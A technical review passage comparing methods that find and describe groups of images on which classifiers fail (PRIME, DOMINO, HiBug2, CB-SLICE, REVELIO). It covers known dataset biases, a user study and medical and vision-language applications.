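The distance results are weaker evidence against methods that use directions. Distance combines all kinds of differences, so two photographs of old women can be far apart because of their hair, pose or background. A single direction might still separate women from men. Jain and colleagues' method relies on such directions, and it worked well on their face dataset, where gender was the main cause of errors. It also found "a photo of a white cat on grass" to be a hard case in CIFAR-10, another collection of small pictures, so searching latent space first can lead to a description with more than one feature. DOMINO also uses more than plain distance, since its mixture model allows a cluster to be wide in some directions and narrow in others.

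Clustering can also help when the description is imperfect. On the Indian street scenes, Csurka and colleagues got very poor results when they skipped clustering and compared all the hard images with all the easy ones. On a different set of street scenes, with a short list of candidate sentences, the model had five hard conditions: tunnels, bridges, traffic lights, buses and snow. Two of their clustering-based methods found four of these conditions and the other two found three, but all four methods also returned many false positives.

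A cluster of errors might be a real failure mode even if no phrase describes it. The images could share a texture or a camera angle that has no tag. PRIME would probably miss this, but someone looking at the images together might notice it. *GH-ESD* describes most existing methods as dividing images either by regions of latent space or by combinations of attributes fixed in advance. An auditor could reasonably run one method of each kind.

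## Using PRIME to find spurious correlations and audit models

Auditors usually don't know in advance what is wrong with a classifier, but two of the PRIME paper's experiments used training data with a documented bias, so readers can compare PRIME's output with that bias.

### Two known biases

Waterbirds images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, about 95% of each type of bird is on its matching background, so the groups to look for are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

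Rezaei and colleagues list eight failure modes for landbirds, and all eight include "water" or "sea". The classifier gets 87.41% of landbirds right overall, but only 62.50% of those tagged "black" and "sea", and 58.82% of those tagged "black", "ledge" and "sea". For waterbirds, the listed failure modes are "stem" (6.67%), "wood" (10.47%) and "stand" with "tree" and "pole" (16.67%), all of which suggest a land background.

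The waterbird results are weaker evidence about the effect of the background than they seem, because the classifier gets only 33% of all waterbirds right. Half the waterbirds in the dataset's standard test images are on land. If Rezaei and colleagues used those images, and the classifier got about 10% of the waterbirds on land right, it got only about 56% of those on water right. The training set has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, which may be why the classifier labels most birds as landbirds. An auditor would notice this from the class accuracy, without running PRIME.

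For CelebA, Rezaei and colleagues deliberately trained the age classifier to be biased toward young women and old men. It should therefore do badly on young men and old women. These are the ten failure modes they print for the class "young", where overall accuracy is 80%:

| Tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| beard | 32.34% |
| man, sing | 33.78% |
| man, sunglasses | 36.11% |
| man, microphone | 40.00% |
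| man, goggles | 41.04% |
| man, laugh | 41.21% |
| black, goggles | 42.65% |
| business suit, smile, stand | 51.11% |
| smile, tie, stand | 58.27% |
| man, white, stand | 69.32% |

Six of the ten include "man", and "beard", "tie" and "business suit" also suggest men. The paper lists nothing for the class "old", so it is unclear whether PRIME found the problem with old women too.

Someone who knew nothing about the bias would probably guess it from either list, but they would have to spot the common element themselves, because neither "water" nor "man" appears alone. The paper prints only 11 of the 21 failure modes for Waterbirds and 10 of the 83 for CelebA, so the single tags may be among the rest, or they may have missed the 30-point cut-off. Counting how often each tag appears across the results would be an easy way to find the common element.

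These two examples are encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how often PRIME recovers a known weak group. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured this for DOMINO on their 1,235 test cases. A similar test of PRIME would train many classifiers with different planted biases and count how many of those biases PRIME found. It would also help to know what share of the misclassified landbirds on water fell inside the reported groups.

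### What an auditor can do with the list

PRIME gives an auditor a list of conditions described in words, each with the classifier's accuracy under that condition. The auditor can look at the photographs that an entry covers, or run the tagger on new photographs and test the classifier on the ones that match a condition. The tags can also serve as search terms for finding more training images, or as prompts for generating them. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that generated images could improve a classifier's accuracy on its failure modes, but they didn't retrain a classifier to test this, and they didn't ask any users to try the list.

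The main risk is mistaking a tag for the cause of the errors. The classifier gets 40% of the young men with microphones right. Many of these men are probably singers on a stage, so the cause of the errors could be the lighting, the pose or an open mouth rather than the microphone. Retraining on more pictures of microphones would then waste effort.

To test for a cause, an auditor has to change one feature and keep the rest of the picture the same. This is easy with Waterbirds, because the auditor can paste the same bird onto a forest and onto a lake. With ordinary photographs, the auditor could remove the microphone with an image editor, but the edit might change other things too.

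Even in Waterbirds, the background is only part of the explanation. In the *CB-SLICE* experiments, three classifiers correctly classified between 80.6% and 83.2% of landbirds on water. The classifier had also wrongly judged one group of misclassified landbirds to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" in that dataset are waterbirds, so this mistake pushed the classifier toward answering "waterbird". RAM is unlikely to have a tag for how large a bird is compared with other birds, so PRIME would probably report the water and miss the size.

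PRIME can also miss failures that depend on how objects relate to each other. *GH-ESD* criticises methods that search combinations of attributes for assuming that failures break down into independent tags. For example, the tags "person" and "car" could describe someone standing in front of a car or someone half hidden behind it. If a model fails only when the person is half hidden, the easier pictures will lower the failure rate for that pair of tags, and PRIME may not report it.

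### A study with human users

The closest evidence on whether people can use this kind of output comes from *Where Does My Model Underperform?* by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023). They tested DOMINO and PLANESPOT, another clustering-based method, with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and an error meant missing an object such as a train or a giraffe.

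Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 images: four from DOMINO, four from PLANESPOT and four made up of randomly chosen errors. They didn't know which method had produced which group. For each group, they wrote down where they thought the model did badly, marked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard the group was to describe.

To check these 180 descriptions, the researchers used CLIP to search for matching images, confirmed the matches by hand and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points below the accuracy for that type of object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the descriptions.

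| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 |
| PLANESPOT | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

For correctness, only the difference between DOMINO and the random errors was statistically significant. DOMINO therefore helped, but more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from it were wrong. This tested DOMINO's clusters but not its captions, which the participants didn't see.

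How well a description fitted the images was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors. A method could show someone 20 trains in snow that the model missed and leave out 100 snowy trains that the model detected. The person would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model has trouble with snow.

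PRIME largely avoids this problem because it measures accuracy on all the images of a class that have the tags, including the ones the classifier got right. The finding is also a reason to give little weight to PRIME's good scores for how well its descriptions match their images.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from DOMINO and PLANESPOT. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. PRIME would give everyone the same words to start from, but they could still interpret "man", "white" and "stand" differently. Only a new study could show how often they would reach the right conclusion.

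### HiBug2 and structured attributes

Like PRIME, Chen and colleagues' HiBug2 method describes images before looking for weak groups, although their paper doesn't cite PRIME. They argue that general tagging models, including RAM, are a poor basis for this because the tags vary too much from image to image to form coherent groups. For example, two similar pictures might be tagged "grass" and "field", which would split them into separate groups.

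HiBug2 uses a fixed set of questions instead. It uses GPT, OpenAI's language model, to generate attributes such as "object pose" and a list of possible values for each, such as "standing" and "lying down". GPT finds these attributes by comparing pairs of images from the dataset and by listing features that could make two classes look alike. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including its sharpness and lighting. GPT then assigns each image one value for each attribute.

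HiBug2's attribute values can record that something is missing, which PRIME's tags can't do. For example, HiBug2 found a group of white teddy bears that aren't holding anything, which a classifier tends to confuse with polar bears. However, HiBug2 will miss a problem if GPT doesn't propose the right attribute.

Chen and colleagues compare their attributes with those from DOMINO and their own earlier method, HiBug, but not with RAM's tags. Their objection to RAM is therefore plausible but untested. Most of PRIME's failure modes on Living17 held up on new photographs, so RAM's tags must be consistent enough for many groups.

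HiBug2 searches combinations of attribute values and skips any with fewer than ten images, along with all longer combinations that contain them. With four attributes, the search was about 510 times faster than brute force. The gain over PRIME would be smaller, because PRIME also skips rare combinations.

For a classifier of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 groups with accuracy at least 20 points below average, while PRIME, with its stricter settings, found 132 failure modes in 17 classes. Many of the 1,086 could be due to chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy on a random group of ten images will be at least 20 points below that about 5% of the time. HiBug2 removes a group if the classifier does better on it than on a larger group that contains it, but unlike PRIME, it doesn't require each extra attribute to make a clear difference.

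Chen and colleagues tested whether their results help to repair a model. They took the worst groups, picked matching images from a separate pool and added them to the training data. They then measured overall performance on other images, using accuracy for classification and average precision for the other two tasks.

| Task | Original | Random extra images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
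| Image classification | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Estimating body poses | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Detecting objects | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

In classification, most of the improvement came from having 500 more images. Random images raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and choosing them with HiBug2 added another 2.2. In object detection, the choice of images accounted for nearly all of the gain. These scores are overall, so they don't measure how much the weak groups improved. An auditor could try this with PRIME by running RAM on a pool of new images and picking the ones that match the failure modes PRIME found.

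HiBug2 also predicts weak groups that the available images don't cover. One method replaces one attribute value in a known weak group with the most similar alternative, and classification accuracy on the resulting groups was 7.6% lower than overall. Another uses GPT to suggest groups from general knowledge, and accuracy on those was 18.4% lower than overall. PRIME has no such step, so it can't flag a combination that is rare in the discovery images.

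### Explanations from inside the model

*CB-SLICE* objects that PRIME's words come from RAM, a model with no connection to the classifier, so they may not reflect how the classifier reached its answer.

The proposed alternative, CB-SLICE, uses a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts such as "black bill" or "lake" and then chooses a class using only those predictions. One can change a predicted concept and see whether the chosen class changes. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most influence the errors, groups the misclassified images by the model's predictions for those concepts, and describes each group with the concepts that set it apart.

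The example of the medium-sized birds shows that the objection is right about causes. But PRIME measures accuracy directly, so if the tags are correct, its basic claim that the classifier is less accurate on certain images holds whatever the cause.

The same paper compares several methods on datasets with known weak groups. Its main measure is Precision@10. For each known group, one finds the best match among a method's groups and counts how many of its ten top-ranked images belong to the known group. The average over the known groups is the score, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for HiBug2 and DOMINO on ordinary neural networks:

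| Dataset | HiBug2 | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| MetaShift | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.55 | 0.44 |

In MetaShift, the weak groups are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the weak groups are certain rare pairs of digits. CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.0, but only on concept bottleneck models, because it can't run on ordinary networks.

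The comparison didn't include PRIME. HiBug2 is a poor stand-in for it, even though both methods search combinations of words, because the experiment changed how HiBug2 works. The search covered all classes together, since searching each class separately gave groups too small to score, and it used correct concept labels instead of GPT's.

Searching all classes together makes the known groups very hard to isolate. The Waterbirds images in this test include 155 landbirds on water and 775 waterbirds on water. A group defined only by a water background would therefore be about 17% landbirds, and one defined only by a land background would be under 2% waterbirds. PRIME searches within each class, so "water" among landbirds would pick out almost exactly the known group if the tags were accurate.

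PRIME might still do badly on the other group, waterbirds on land, because the test has only 44 images of them. Rezaei and colleagues required at least 100 images per group on Waterbirds, so PRIME couldn't report any part of this one.

PRIME also has the practical advantage of working on any image classifier whose predictions the auditor can see. CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and images with concept labels. An auditor could train such a model in place of an ordinary network, but it may have different weaknesses. In the Waterbirds experiments, the ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of waterbirds on land, while the two concept bottleneck models correctly classified 47.7% and 63.6%. An auditor who studied either of those models would learn less about the network in use. Building a concept bottleneck on top of the existing network might reduce this problem.

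### Medical images

A general tagger like RAM is a poor fit for X-rays. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) takes its words from radiologists' reports instead. Its method extends DOMINO, so it clusters the images first, and it can cluster them using the report and the scan's recorded details as well as the image itself. It then looks for words that are more common in the reports of a misclassified group than in those of correctly classified images.

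One test of PRIME used chest X-ray classifiers with three deliberately introduced flaws to check whether the method found them. In one case, the training data linked medical devices with the absence of a collapsed lung, so the classifier could miss a collapsed lung when a device was visible. PRIME described the errors with words that included "tube" and "line", which refer to the devices. In another case, the training data had very few side views of patients with enlarged hearts, and the most distinctive word in PRIME's description was "lateral", the term for a side view.

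Precision@10 for the device problem was 0.57 with images alone and 0.64 with images and recorded details, compared with 0.47 for ungrouped errors. For the side views, it was 0.62 with images alone and 0.91 with recorded details alone. The 0.91 is unsurprising, since the recorded details state the view. All these scores are probably optimistic, because Liu and colleagues allowed up to five groups per run and reported the one that best matched the known flaw, whereas an auditor wouldn't know which group to trust.

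The third flaw was wrong labels on some frontal views, where the most distinctive word was "portable". This was a useful clue only to someone who knew that hospitals use portable machines for certain frontal X-rays. Report words would be worth trying as tags in a PRIME-style search. Some reports also state that a device is absent, which RAM's tags can't indicate.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, so there may be no fixed set of classes to search. In *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested such models with multiple-choice questions about driving and household safety. The paper doesn't cite PRIME, but its method, REVELIO, similarly aims to find combinations of named conditions under which a model often fails.

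The main difference is that REVELIO creates its own pictures. A person first lists the concepts, such as "cyclist", "foggy" or "barrier far ahead", and writes rules that determine the right answer. A driving simulator or an image generator then produces scenes with the chosen concepts, and the model must choose, for example, whether to stop, slow down or continue. A combination of concepts counts as a failure mode if the model is wrong at least 60% of the time.

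Thirty driving concepts give about a billion combinations, and every test costs money, so REVELIO tries only about 200 of them, with five pictures each. One version starts with single concepts, keeps the five most promising and adds another concept to each, up to five concepts per combination. It favours combinations with high failure rates and penalises those that overlap with ones it has already kept. A second version uses these early results to train a statistical model that predicts the failure rate of untried combinations and how uncertain each prediction is, then uses those predictions to choose what to test next.

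Chaudhary and colleagues retested the ten worst combinations for each model on 20 pictures each. For driving, the combinations from the second version had average failure rates of 94% to 100%. The household rates were much lower, at 27% to 75%. The lowest rate came from the first version, whose top ten combinations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only about 2% of the time on the retest.

Five pictures are too few to avoid this problem. If a model is wrong on 20% of the pictures for some combination, it will get at least three out of five wrong about 6% of the time. When the researchers used ten pictures per combination and tested half as many combinations, the first version found no household failure modes for Gemini 3 Flash.

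Some of the apparent household errors also came from problems with the pictures or labels. Two reviewers looked at 200 pictures, on which the model had given 21 wrong answers. They attributed four of these answers to faulty pictures and seven to debatable labels, such as one on whether a covered electrical outlet near a toddler is safe.

Creating images makes it easier to study causes, because a researcher can add or remove one concept and measure the difference. The effects of separate concepts don't just add up. With a barrier in cloudy weather, the failure rate was 15.6 points higher than the separate effects would predict, while combining an obstruction with a traffic cone lowered the failure rate from 39.7% to 5.7%. A search that builds only on the worst smaller combinations can therefore miss serious failures. PRIME's full search avoids this problem but can only try combinations that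 occur in enough photographs.
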